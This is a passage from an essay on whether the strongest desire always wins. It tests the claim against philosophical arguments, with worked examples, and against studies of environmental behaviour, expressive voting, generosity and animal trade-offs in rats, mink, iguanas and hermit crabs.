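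These measures can give different results. Baker argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that both motivational force and felt intensity seem relevant to a desire's strength, but that if we explain strength in these terms, what we want is often indeterminate. The dispute about Sally concerns only motivational strength, so her feelings, attention and brain signals matter only as evidence of it.

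### Predicting a conflict from earlier choices

The claim that the strongest desire wins need not be true by definition if we estimate the desires' strengths before they conflict. Suppose that, before the dinner, we know how Sally spends her money. On evenings when she was not dieting, she would pay up to about £6 for a slice of key lime pie. Since she started the diet, she has often bought lunch from a shop that sells two equally tasty salads. One has fewer calories, by about the number in a slice of pie, and she will pay up to about £9 extra for it.

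She has not yet had to choose between the pie and the diet. If the strengths stay the same at the restaurant, her desire to keep to the diet is £3 stronger than her desire for the pie, and she will refuse a free slice. She should still refuse if a friend offers her £2 to eat it, because £6 plus £2 is less than £9. If the friend offers £5, she should accept.

These predictions can fail. Suppose that Sally's choices follow the logistic rule, with T equal to £1. She should then refuse the free slice at about nineteen dinners out of twenty. If she refuses at only ten, either we have misjudged the strengths or Sally does not simply act on the stronger desire.

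Suppose instead that the pie is worth £9 to her and the diet £6. The low-influence picture predicts that she will refuse the pie at about one dinner in twenty. If she refuses it at fifteen in twenty, defenders of willpower will see some support for their view. Byrnes could answer that the diner's desire to keep to the diet is stronger at the restaurant because her friends are watching. That may be true, but then she should also pay more than £6 extra for the lighter salad when she has lunch with them, which we can check.

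The claim that the strongest desire wins has more content when it covers more desires. Ten desires produce 45 possible conflicts between pairs. If each desire has a single strength, nine well-chosen comparisons are enough to fix the differences in strength among all ten, and we can then predict the results of the other 36 conflicts. We could not make these predictions if we were free to assign new strengths after every choice.

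Whether willpower influenced the earlier choices is harder to rule out. If Sally needed willpower to buy the lighter salad, then the £9 measures her desire and her willpower together, and our prediction could succeed for the wrong reason. The risk is smaller because the salads taste the same, so the only temptation she has to resist is keeping her money. But someone who finds spending money painful might need willpower for that too.

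Reid agreed that we can often infer people's actions from their motives with great probability. He thought we should expect this if people were free, because the foolish would prefer present pleasure and the wise would prefer a greater, later good. A good record of predictions would therefore not show that Sally was unable to do otherwise, but it would still count against the view that weaker desires often defeat stronger ones.

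### What defenders of the principle can say

Sinhababu defends the theory that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that we act on the stronger of two desire-belief pairs. Critics say this is true only if "desire" means any mental state that can cause action when combined with such a belief. They say the theory is false if "desire" has a more interesting meaning.

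Sinhababu replies that desire, on his account, does more than cause action. It also causes pleasure and displeasure, directs attention, and becomes more powerful when we picture its object vividly. The theory therefore predicts how people feel when they deliberate, and he says we would have reason to reject it if people did not have these experiences. He offers it as a truth about human beings, not about every possible agent.

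This is a good answer to the charge that the theory is trivial. But if calm passions can motivate strongly while producing little feeling, someone could use them to explain away any case in which the more intensely felt desire lost. To avoid that, the defender has to say in advance when a strong desire should be calm, for instance after years of habit.

The reference to pairs also matters. A man may want to go to a concert much more than he wants to see a film, but queue at the cinema because he thinks the concert has almost certainly sold out. Suppose his desires for the concert and the film have strengths of 10 and 4, he puts his chances of getting in at 20 and 90 per cent, and we can multiply strength by chance to get his motivation. His motivation is then 2 to try for the concert and 3.6 to queue at the cinema. If we set aside his chances, he is pursuing what he wants less, but his total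 motivation favours the cinema, and he needs no willpower to go there.

Another way to protect the principle is to credit people with further desires. Richard Holton, who defends a separate faculty of willpower, considers this move in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*. His example is a smoker who wants to give up soon but, when a cigarette is in front of her, wants to smoke it more than she wants to resist. She can always smoke one more and still give up soon, so it seems that she never will, even if she wants to give up more than she wants any one cigarette. Now suppose that she resolves to stop on a certain date and has a strong desire to keep her resolutions. When the date arrives, smoking the next cigarette would break her resolution. If her desire to keep it is stronger than her desire to smoke, she stops, and in doing so acts on her strongest desire.

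She might instead come to believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette, and that she never will if she smokes it. Her desire to give up would then count directly against smoking this cigarette. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would hold both beliefs, since many people give up only after several attempts. He also thinks the desire to be resolute would have to be so strong that it approached a fetish in order to outweigh the desire to smoke.

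We can test for a desire of that strength. If keeping resolutions matters more to the smoker than tobacco does, she should also keep trivial ones, such as a resolution to finish a dull novel. If she gives up the novel without regret, it is less plausible that a general desire to be resolute keeps her from smoking.

Some philosophers reject the Law of Desire. Randolph Clarke's *Doing What One Wants Less* (1994) reappraises it. Barnes argues for the law but grants that Sripada's theory of willpower is a counterexample to the version his own argument supports. He thinks a reformulated version survives. If the law can have counterexamples, it is not true by definition. But if someone saved it by exempting acts of willpower, we could no longer use it to determine whether Sally could refuse the pie while wanting it most.

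### Desires with two values

All of these measures assume that each desire has one strength at a time. The philosopher Joshua Gert has argued that we may often need two values to describe a desire's capacity to motivate, neither of which is its strength. If so, it may be wrong to say that when two desires conflict, either one is stronger or they are equally strong. Gert does not appeal to vagueness, to the difficulty of finding out how strong desires are, or to incommensurability, the idea that there is no common scale on which to compare them.

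An invented example shows how two values could have this result. Let the "reach" of a desire be how much opposition it can lead a person to overcome, and let its "hold" be how much reach an opposing desire needs before she may act against it. A person may then act on one desire instead of another if the reach of the first is at least equal to the hold of the second. Suppose that a woman called Ruth has these three desires:

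| Desire | Reach | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| To help a stranger | 10 | 2 |
| To avoid pain | 6 | 6 |
| To watch a film | 3 | 1 |

Ruth may donate bone marrow to a stranger despite the pain, because 10 is more than 6. But she may also decline because of the pain, since 6 is more than 2. She will never put up with that much pain to watch the film, because 3 is less than 6. If helping only meant missing the film, she may help, but she may also watch the film instead, because 3 is more than 2.

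We cannot describe these choices by giving each desire one fixed strength. Ruth may go either way between helping and avoiding pain, so those desires would have to be equally strong. Her desire to avoid pain is stronger than her desire to watch the film, so her desire to help would also have to be stronger than her desire to watch the film. She would then always miss the film to help, but sometimes she watches it instead.

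The desires to help and to avoid pain are not equally strong either. If they were, slightly more pain would settle the matter. Suppose the donation becomes a little more painful, and both figures for avoiding pain rise to 7. Ruth may still go either way, because 10 is more than 7 and 7 is more than 2. Neither reach nor hold is a good candidate for strength on its own, since the desire to help has more reach than the desire to avoid pain but less hold.

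Byrnes would probably say that Ruth's desire to help varies from day to day. When its strength is 8, she will put up with pain to help a stranger, and when its strength is 2, she prefers the film. This explains the same choices with only one value for each desire. To decide between the explanations, we could offer Ruth several ways of doing the same amount of good within an hour. If her desire to help is weak that day, she should refuse both to bear the pain and to miss the film. On the account with two values, she may refuse to miss the film for a stranger but still be willing to bear the pain for one.

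If Ruth does behave that way, neither her desire to help nor her desire to avoid pain is the stronger, so neither the low-influence picture nor the override picture describes her conflict. Some desires would still be weak in any sense that matters. For example, Byrnes's desire to put his legs up has almost no reach, since he will not cross a room to satisfy it, and almost no hold, since nearly anything else he wants can lead him to ignore it.

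## Do weak motives matter only when acting on them is cheap?

If the low-influence picture is right, other weak motives should follow the same pattern as Byrnes's desire to put his legs up. A mild concern for the environment, or for a stranger's welfare, should affect what people do when the behavioural cost of acting on it is low, and have almost no effect when that cost is high. A behavioural cost is anything that counts against an action for the person, including money, time, effort, discomfort and the alternatives she gives up. Researchers can measure or change many of these costs, and have looked for the pattern in recycling, voting and gifts of money.

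### Environmental concern and the low-cost hypothesis

Many people who say they care about the environment still drive to work. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) propose a low-cost hypothesis that would explain this. They suggest that environmental concern has less effect on behaviour the more money, time or effort the behaviour takes. A concerned woman may sort her glass because the container is on her way to the shops, but fly to Spain because the train takes two days. The two researchers tested the hypothesis in two ways with data from a random-sample survey of 2,307 people in Germany, and the evidence favoured it.

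Surveys might make concern seem to matter more for actions that take little effort or money even if it didn't, because concerned people may find it easier to exaggerate how carefully they sort their glass than to hide that they own a car. The effort or money an action takes may also differ between people for reasons connected with their attitudes, for example if concerned people choose to live near a railway station.

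An experimenter can avoid both problems by setting the costs and watching what people do. *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations* (2019) reports an online experiment in which participants made choices that involved real money and had consequences outside the experiment. Environmental attitudes affected behaviour only in the low-cost situations.

### Attitudes that offset costs

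The psychologist Florian Kaiser and his colleagues have a different account, which they call the Campbell paradigm after the psychologist Donald Campbell. In this account, a person's attitude offsets the costs of acting on it, whether those costs are low or high. The stronger her attitude, the higher the costs she will overcome. They usually express this with the logistic choice rule, setting T to 1 and replacing the difference between two motives with the person's attitude minus the cost.

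Suppose that Nora has an attitude of 3 towards protecting the environment and Paul has an attitude of 1. The formula gives these chances that each will act:

| Action | Cost | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning bottles | 0 | 95% | 73% |
| Taking the train to work | 3 | 50% | 12% |
| Giving up the car | 5 | 12% | 2% |

Paul may care about the environment exactly as much as he says. He returns most of his bottles but keeps his car because an attitude of 1 rarely offsets a behavioural cost of 5. Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021) suggest in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude* that people seem not to live up to their attitudes partly because researchers have ignored behavioural costs.

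The same reasoning applies to difficulties that come from a person's surroundings. If the buses to Paul's office ran twice as often, leaving the car at home would be easier, and he would do so more often without caring any more than before. In *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Travel Behavior*, Taube and Kaiser examine this idea in three studies, with 529, 382 and 176 participants.

Reid's objection to measuring a motive's strength by whether it prevails also applies to the Campbell paradigm, because its supporters infer the strength of a person's attitude from the difficulties she overcomes to act on it.

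The paradigm still makes claims that could be false. It puts actions in a single order of difficulty, so people who do the hard things should nearly always do the easy ones too. If many people gave up their cars but would not return a bottle, that would be evidence against the paradigm. Researchers can also compare its estimates of difficulty with difficulties they set themselves. Kaiser and Lange did this with 183 people, using waiting times of different lengths. Waiting time is a good choice because researchers can measure it independently of what people decide to do.

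### Why low cost is not enough

The low-cost hypothesis and the Campbell paradigm sound opposed, but the paradigm's own formula implies that attitudes make little difference when costs are very high. Take two people who differ only in attitude, one with +1 and the other with -1, and add up everything else that counts for or against the action:

| Other considerations | Attitude +1 | Attitude -1 | Difference |
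|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units against | 5% | 0.7% | 4 points |
| 2 units against | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| Balanced | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 2 units in favour | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 4 units in favour | 99.3% | 95% | 4 points |

The attitude adds or subtracts one unit in every row. This shifts the chance of acting by 46 percentage points when the other considerations balance, but by only 4 points when they total 4 units in either direction.

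The lower half of the table counts against the view that weak motives matter when acting on them is cheap. If a council collects recycling from the door and fines people who put bottles in the rubbish, recycling is about as easy as it could be. Nearly everyone will do it, including those who don't care, so we would learn little about people's attitudes from watching them. The considerations for and against an action can also be closely balanced when the action is very expensive. If a heat pump costs a man £10,000 and saves him about £10,000 in fuel, a slight concern for the climate could make him buy it. A weak motive's influence therefore depends on how closely the other considerations balance, as the margin rule implies.

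This may be why researchers have disagreed about the direction of the effect. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, list three proposals: as behaviour becomes more difficult, attitudes might matter steadily more, steadily less, or most at some middle level of difficulty. All three could be right about different parts of the table. If an action that nearly everyone performs becomes harder, we move up from the bottom row and attitudes matter more. If the action in a balanced choice becomes harder, attitudes matter less, as the low-cost hypothesis says. Over the whole range, the effect rises and then falls.

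In a study of recycling in Fairfax County, Virginia, attitudes mattered less when recycling was easier. For *Influences on Attitude-Behavior Relationships*, Guagnano, Stern and Dietz (1995) interviewed 257 people by telephone, 26 per cent of whom had bins for kerbside collection. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory that people act on a moral norm when they are aware of the consequences of their behaviour and feel responsible for them. The theory predicted who recycled among households without bins, but not among those with them. If ease were all that mattered, moral attitudes should have made the most difference in the households with bins. Perhaps a bin at the kerb made recycling so easy that people did it whatever they thought of it. But only about 67 households had bins, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect among them.

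### Do attitudes lose their force when costs are high?

In a stronger version of the low-cost hypothesis, attitudes count for less in people's decisions when much is at stake. Suppose the other considerations total 4 units against acting, and each person's attitude has only half its usual weight. The person with the favourable attitude would then act 2.9 per cent of the time, and the person with the unfavourable attitude 1.1 per cent. With attitudes at full weight, the figures would be 4.7 and 0.7 per cent.

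*The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior* contrasts these two possibilities. Theories of rational action imply that the effects of attitudes and costs add together, while the low-cost hypothesis implies that an attitude's effect depends on the cost. The contrast is harder to test than it sounds, because effects that add together in the formula don't add together in percentages. A researcher who measured an attitude's effect only in percentage points would find a smaller effect at high cost, even if the attitude's weight in the formula stayed the same.

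To avoid this mistake, we can compare odds, the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting. In every row of the table, the odds for the person with the favourable attitude are about 7.4 times the odds for the other person. If the attitudes had half their usual weight, the ratio would be about 2.7. So the stronger version predicts that this ratio falls as acting gets harder, while the simple additive model predicts no change.

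The ratio is hard to estimate when few people act. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 73 and 27 per cent, a researcher needs roughly 15 people with each attitude. For a difference between 4.7 and 0.7 per cent, she needs about 250 of each. A study that finds no effect of attitudes on demanding behaviour may therefore have missed a small one. Both versions give a weak motive little influence over such behaviour, so finding little influence is consistent with both.

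In *Curbside Collection and Participation in Household Waste Recycling*, Best and Kneip (2014) studied what happened when recycling became easier in Cologne, using data on 1,567 people in three districts. In one district, the city began collecting recycling from people's homes. Residents had previously carried it to collection points. In the published version, Best and Kneip report that the change raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points for plastic and packaging but had no effect for paper. The size of the effect varied with how far away people's collection point had been and with their environmental attitudes.

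The additive model predicts this kind of variation. Suppose home collection removes an inconvenience that weighed 2 units against recycling. If a resident's motives favoured throwing plastic away by 1 unit, they now favour recycling it by 1 unit, and her chance of recycling rises from 27 to 73 per cent. The chance rises only from 95 to 99 per cent for a neighbour whose motives already favoured recycling by 3 units. Perhaps most people who would ever recycle paper were already carrying it to the collection point, which would explain why the new scheme made no difference to paper recycling.

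### Votes that cost almost nothing

Voting is a convenient test of the low-influence picture, because a vote can express support for an expensive policy at almost no expected cost to the voter. In 1971 the economist Gordon Tullock compared deciding whether to give $100 to charity with voting on whether to tax everyone in a group $100 and give the proceeds to charity. A person who would rather keep her money won't donate. But voting for the tax costs her $100 only if her vote decides the result, so she may still vote for it.

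Suppose that voting for a tax that funds a good cause gives a woman moral satisfaction worth 50 cents, and the tax would cost her $10. If her vote has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive, the expected cost of supporting the tax is 10 cents, so she votes for it. At a 5 per cent chance she would be indifferent, and above that she would vote against it. If everyone in her town felt as she does, they might all vote for the tax and each lose $10, though none of them would have donated a dollar on their own.

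This works only if she gets her 50 cents from voting itself. If she valued the good the tax would do at 50 cents, she would have to multiply that by 1 per cent as well, and the resulting half a cent is less than 10 cents. Economists call voting expressive when people vote for the satisfaction of supporting something, and instrumental when they vote to change the result. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, recall a comparison with sports fans, who cheer to show loyalty and don't expect their cheering to win the match.

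In a large election, a very weak expressive motive should be enough to outweigh self-interest. Tyran and Wagner cite an estimate that a vote in the 2008 American presidential election had an average chance of 1 in 60 million of being decisive. At those odds, satisfaction worth one cent would outweigh any personal loss below $600,000.

People vote even when they can't affect the result. In French presidential elections, some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had become public. Tyran and Wagner report an estimate that this information reduced turnout there by about 11 per cent, so most of the people who would otherwise have voted still did. They must have had another motive strong enough to get them to a polling station. But we can't tell from this whether they would have voted differently if their votes had mattered more, as the low-cost theory of expressive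 voting predicts.

### Experiments on voting

Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, tested this prediction with 220 people in classrooms. He gave each person about $10 and had them vote, in groups of 10 or 30, on a proposal to donate the money to charity. Under one rule, everyone donated if enough people approved, while under another, only those who had voted in favour donated. Tyran varied the share of votes needed to pass the proposal from 1 to 99 per cent, and asked people how they expected the others to vote.

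Suppose the proposal needs half the votes and a woman expects 80 per cent of the others to approve. Under the first rule she will lose her $10 however she votes, so voting in favour costs her nothing, whereas under the second rule it costs her $10. The low-cost theory predicts more votes in favour under the first rule. It also predicts that a woman who expects only 10 per cent to approve will be more willing to vote in favour than one who expects a close result, because she expects the proposal to fail anyway.

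Overall, Tyran's results did not support the theory. The more approval people expected from others, the more likely they were to approve the proposal themselves. Those who were sure that it would fail could have supported it for free, but they tended not to. The working-paper version of *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* suggests that expectations change the benefits of expressive voting, not its costs. People may enjoy supporting a good cause more when others support it too. If so, the moral motive was weaker in the cases where acting on it cost least, and its failure to affect votes in those cases would not refute the low-influence picture.

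Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni got a more favourable result in 2009, with 104 people in groups of 4 to 24. As Tyran and Wagner describe the experiment, voters could earn more from option B, while option A was better for group members who had no vote. Option A also made earnings more equal and their total larger. Voters could pay a little money to vote or abstain for free. The computer chose one voter at random, and that person's choice decided the result for everyone. Each voter therefore knew the chance that her choice would count, which varied from 9 to 100 per cent.

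As this chance rose, voters chose the selfish option more often and the ethical option less often, as the low-cost theory predicts. Support for the ethical option fell less steeply than support for the selfish option rose, because people could also abstain. Fewer than half of those who voted chose the ethical option.

Results like these could come from carelessness. Suppose a purely selfish man follows the logistic rule with T equal to $1 and would earn $4 more from the selfish option. If his choice is certain to count, he picks the ethical option about 2 per cent of the time. If it has a 1 per cent chance of counting, the expected difference is only 4 cents, and he picks the ethical option 49 per cent of the time. He would appear to acquire a moral preference as his choice became less likely to count, even though he has none.

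Moses Shayo and Alon Harel added a third option to detect careless choices. It paid the decisive voter the same but left the other paid members worse off, so someone choosing carelessly should pick it too. Each group of six had four regular voters with money at stake and two observers with none. The regular voters chose an equal division 29 per cent of the time when they had a 24 per cent chance of deciding the result, and 40 per cent of the time when the chance was 0.01 per cent. The difference was in the predicted direction but significant only at the 10 per cent level.

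The observers chose the equal division between 75 and 100 per cent of the time, whatever their chance of deciding the result. Regular voters with a 0.01 per cent chance of deciding it also had almost nothing at stake, so if they had been weighing expected costs, we would expect them to choose much as the observers did. But only 40 per cent of them chose equality. Perhaps they thought about losing the money and paid little attention to how unlikely that was. Tyran and Wagner note that people often find probability hard to grasp and don't usually think about it when they vote. Byrnes could accept this explanation, since in his model a motive's strength depends on the thought the person has in mind.

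In a larger experiment by Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad, 459 people started with $5, $10 or $15 and chose whether to equalize their money within groups of nine. They favoured doing so in 49 per cent of their choices, and changing the chance that their choice would be decisive made no difference to how they chose. But when 418 people voted on donations in a study by Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert, they voted for the donation more often if they thought their vote was unlikely to decide the result. They also favoured charities that they considered important and those that were popular with others.

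Of the nine experiments that Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the low-cost theory, three support it weakly and four do not support it. This count may overstate the support, because one of the three weakly supportive experiments, a study of redistribution, found a difference that was not statistically significant. The results count against the idea that people reliably act on weak moral motives whenever the expected cost is low. They do not favour the override picture either, since a moral motive that wins when a vote is almost free has not defeated a stronger one.

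### How does generosity change with its price?

Voters have to estimate how likely they are to lose money, but when people divide money directly, the experimenter can tell them exactly what generosity will cost. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. In one decision, a token was worth 3 points to the student and 1 point to the partner, so each point for the partner cost the student 3 points. In another, the values were reversed, so each point for the partner cost the student a third of a point. Each student made eight or eleven such decisions, and the experimenters carried out one at random, paying 10 cents a point.

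Dividing the average number of tokens that students passed by the number available gives the following shares:

| Cost of one point for the partner | Share of tokens passed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.33 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 30–32% |
| 1 | 17–24% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 9% |

Only the last group of students faced the lowest and highest prices, so the figures for those prices are less certain. On average, generosity falls gradually as giving becomes more expensive, but it doesn't vanish at any price tested.

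An average can fall gradually even if each person has a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds differ. Eleven of the students did switch sharply, passing all their tokens when each was worth more to the partner than to themselves and keeping them all when it was worth less. Forty students kept everything at every price. Another 25 always made both people's earnings equal, so they passed more tokens when giving was expensive. If each of 40 tokens is worth 3 points to the student and 1 point to the partner, the student has to pass 30 to make the earnings equal. With the values reversed, she has to pass only 10.

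These 25 students passed more than half of all the tokens passed when each point cost 3. Without them, the share passed falls from about 33 per cent at a price of one third to about 11 per cent at a price of 3, a much steeper decline than the table shows. Their motive was not weak, since they gave up 90 of the 120 points they could have kept to make the earnings equal at the higher price.

The remaining 100 students did not match any of these patterns exactly. Andreoni and Miller grouped them by the pattern they came closest to and fitted a smooth function to each group's choices. The 43 who came closest to pure selfishness are the best example of people with a weak generous motive. The function for this group implies that they would give up about 23 per cent of their possible earnings when a point for the partner cost a third of a point, 5 per cent when it cost one point, and less than 1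 per cent when it cost three. Their generosity became very small as the price rose, but there was no threshold.

Under the margin rule, a person takes whichever option has more in its favour. This need not produce a threshold in the students' giving, because they could pass any number of tokens, so each token was a separate choice. Suppose a woman would give up 3 points to get her partner his first point, so that he doesn't leave with nothing, but only 1 point for another once he has 10, and a quarter of a point once he has 30. The more points she must give up for each point he gets, the sooner she will stop, so the amount she gives will fall gradually even though she always acts on the stronger motive.

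Other researchers have also found that people differ greatly in how they respond to prices. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Kariv and Markovits (2005) used a graphical version of the task to collect many choices from each person. Preferences ranged from perfect selfishness to maximizing the total or helping whoever had less. In *Giving According to GARP*, a review of the original experiment, Eckel concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as they respond to the price of goods.

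Andreoni and Miller were mainly interested in whether each person's choices were consistent. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out certain circles of choices. For example, a student violates it if she chooses one division when she could have had another, and then chooses the second when she could have had the first with points to spare. Only 3 of the 176 students violated the axiom by more than a small amount. When simulated students divided their tokens at random, 78 per cent of them violated it over eight decisions. So most of the students traded their own earnings against their partner's in a stable way, as we would expect if each motive had a fairly constant strength during the experiment.

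A consistent record does not rule out willpower, though. A student who wanted the money more but used willpower to pass half her tokens every time would be just as consistent.

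## How do animals settle conflicts between a weak and a strong drive?

Andreoni and Miller set the price of generosity, but they could not control how generous each student already was. Experimenters who work with rats have more control over drives, which in this research are motives such as hunger or fear. They can make a rat hungry by withholding food, make it afraid of a place by shocking it there, and measure each drive separately before the two conflict. If these measurements predict what the rat does in the conflict, the claim that the stronger drive wins avoids Reid's charge of circularity.

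### Approach and avoidance

In the 1940s the psychologist Neal Miller studied rats that had learned to run down an alley for food and had then been shocked where they ate. When returned to the start of the alley, a rat would typically run part of the way towards the food, slow down and stop.

Miller explained this by assuming that the rat's tendencies to approach and to avoid the food both become stronger as it gets nearer, but that the tendency to avoid rises more steeply. He also assumed that greater hunger strengthens the tendency to approach, and a stronger shock strengthens the tendency to avoid. Finally, he assumed that when the two conflict, the rat acts on whichever is stronger at that point in the alley. This last assumption is a testable form of the low-influence picture.

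J. S. Brown published the best-known measurements in 1948. He put each rat in a harness attached to a spring, so that he could hold the rat back for a moment and record how hard it pulled. One group had learned to run to food and had not eaten for 48 hours. Another group had received strong shocks at the end of the alley and had never found food there. These were their average pulls, in rounded figures:

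| Distance from the end of the alley | Pull towards food | Pull away from shock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 56 g | 198 g |
| 170 cm | 41 g | 2 g |

At 30 cm from the end, the rats pulled about three and a half times as hard to get away from the shock as they did to reach food. At 170 cm, they pulled about twenty times as hard to reach food as to get away from the shock. A rat with both kinds of training should therefore advance from the far point and retreat from the near one, even though its hunger and its memory of the shocks are the same in both places. If the pulls change evenly with distance, they are equal about 140 cm from the end, at roughly 44 grams each, and the rat should stop near there.

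At each point, this rat acts on whichever drive is stronger. Its fear is strong near the food but measures only 2 grams at the start, where its hunger is stronger, so it sets off. An observer who knows that the rat will flee if we put it down beside the food may wrongly think that its hunger has defeated a much stronger fear.

The weaker drive still affects how far the rat goes. If extra hunger added 10 grams to the pull towards food at every distance, the two pulls would be equal at about 132 cm, so the rat would get 8 cm closer to the food. Miller and his colleagues found that hungrier rats went further before stopping and rats given stronger shocks stopped sooner.

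Brown measured the two drives in different rats and at only two distances, so the exact stopping point is a guess. Miller thought that fear fell off more steeply because it depended on the sight and smell of the place, whereas a rat carries its hunger with it. But fear does not always fall off more steeply. Eliot Hearst trained monkeys, in a bright light, to press a lever to avoid shock and to pull a chain for food. When he varied the brightness, the monkeys' responses for food fell off much more sharply than their responses to avoid shock, and he confirmed this with rats. Teaching the monkeys to tell brightness levels apart made both responses more selective, but they still tried to avoid shock over a wider range than they tried to get food.

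Brown's figures may be right for his alley, since Hearst varied brightness rather than distance, and pressing a lever to prevent a shock differs from running away from a dangerous place. Hearst's results affect where we should expect each drive to be stronger, but they do not suggest that the weaker drive ever wins.

### What an animal will pay

Brown's spring recorded a brief pull, whereas demand studies test how much an animal will work for something over days or weeks. This gives a rough measure of how strongly the animal wants it.

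Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used the method to settle an argument. Opponents of fur farming said that mink, which swim and hunt over long territories in the wild, must be frustrated in a small wire cage. Defenders replied that farmed mink were healthy and bred well. The researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes tests on 16 farm-raised animals. Each mink could leave its ordinary cage through one-way doors to reach seven compartments. One had a pool of water 20 cm deep, and others had a second nest, a raised platform, toys, a tunnel, or new objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much the mink would do just for more space. The researchers added weights of 0 to 1.25 kg to the doors, keeping each weight for seven days.

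The researchers calculated measures of how much the mink valued each compartment. The reservation price is the heaviest door that an animal will push, and total expenditure combines the weight of the door with the number of visits. Consumer surplus is the area under a curve that plots visits against door weight. Elasticity is how steeply visits fall as the door gets heavier. Suppose a mink visits the pool and the nest 20 times each when the doors weigh 0.5 kg, but visits the pool 18 times and the nest 5 times when they weigh 1 kg. Its demand for the pool is inelastic, and its desire for the nest is the weaker of the two, though nobody could have known this from the visits at 0.5 kg alone.

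The pool came first on every measure. The researchers then denied 14 of the mink one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by about 34 per cent without the pool and 50 per cent without food. It did not rise when they blocked the second nest or the empty compartment, which the mink had valued less. The hormone measurements provide evidence of how strongly the mink wanted the pool, independent of the animals' choices.

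Some of the rise in cortisol may reflect activity rather than distress, because cortisol also helps supply energy for movement, and without the pool it rose most in the mink that became most active. The manuscript describes the effects of losing the pool and losing food as not significantly different, but the test statistic it gives, 2.47 for 14 animals, would normally indicate a significant difference. Either the description or the statistic may be a misprint. It is safer to conclude that losing the pool was stressful than that it was as stressful as losing food.

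Demand studies can also give a wrong measure of how strong a desire is. If the heaviest door in a study is 1.25 kg, an animal that would push a 3 kg door looks no keener than one that would push only 1.25 kg. Animals may also change how they use a resource when it becomes harder to get. In an early experiment by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues, rats that had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food went less often but ate larger meals. Someone who counted only their visits would have underestimated how much they wanted the food.

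A mink that works hard to reach a pool it has used may not miss one it has never seen. *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science* reports that mink consistently place a high value on swimming water in demand experiments, but describes the wider evidence on whether they need to swim as disparate. The main limitation for the two accounts is that only a heavy door opposed the mink's desires. The study ranks the desires, but we would have to set them against each other to find out whether the ranking predicts which one wins.

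### Cold lettuce and electric shocks

Trade-off experiments put two motives into conflict and vary the strength of at least one. Balaskó and Cabanac (1998), in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict between temperature regulation and palatable food*, gave young green iguanas a warm refuge with ordinary food in it. The iguanas had to go out into the cold to get lettuce, which they like.

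The iguanas spent no longer at the lettuce when sessions with it were up to eight days apart than when they were a day apart, so they were not making up for something missing from their diet. In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the temperature around the lettuce. The colder it was, the less often the iguanas visited and the less time they spent eating. The taste for lettuce is a good example of a weak motive, and it influenced the iguanas less as acting on it exposed them to more cold.

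Balaskó and Cabanac concluded that lizards can compare cold and taste in a "common currency", a single scale for very different goods and harms. Cabanac thought this currency was pleasure, and he found a similar pattern in people. In experiments described in *Levels of Valence*, volunteers rated the discomfort in their chest and legs as they walked on a treadmill. When they could later choose the speed or the slope, their choices matched the sum of the two ratings. How long people held a painful position for money also fitted the sum of the pain and the reward. However, an animal may not do this sum every time it acts. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends the idea but accepts that a brain might use the common scale only while learning what to do.

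Robert Elwood and his colleagues studied a stronger conflict in hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells. A crab will not normally leave its shell unless it has another to move into, because it is almost defenceless outside. Elwood and Mirjam Appel put crabs in shells fitted with wires and gave them shocks of increasing voltage. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reports that most of the crabs eventually got out. Crabs in a preferred species of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in a less preferred species left at 14.99 volts.

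Elwood adds in a second review, *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* (2025), that the type of shell did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched. So the better shell influenced whether they left, and not simply by protecting them from the current.

These figures fit the margin rule well. On average, a crab would stay in either kind of shell at 12 volts and leave either kind at 20. Its preference for one species of shell over the other decides what it does only between about 15 and 18 volts. The researchers knew which species crabs preferred before giving any shocks, so they did not have to infer the preference from which crabs stayed.

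In another experiment, Elwood and Appel gave ten shocks of only 8 volts. Most crabs stayed in their shells, and those that left were again more often in shells of the less preferred species. The researchers then offered the crabs that had stayed a new shell of the same species. Compared with crabs that had received no shocks, they went to it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in. Shocked crabs behaved differently towards new shells even when the offer came a day later. The motive to get away from the old shell was too weak to make a crab go without a shell, but strong enough to make it swap one for another of the same kind. If the researchers had stopped watching when the shocks ended, they might have thought that 8 volts had no effect on the crabs that stayed.

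### Does the weaker motive act gradually or at a threshold?

The iguanas could spend slightly less time on the lettuce for each drop in temperature, just as the students could divide their tokens. A hermit crab either leaves its shell or stays, so we should expect a threshold. The strengths of the motives may change smoothly in both cases. They do in Miller's model, yet the rat still turns back at a particular point.

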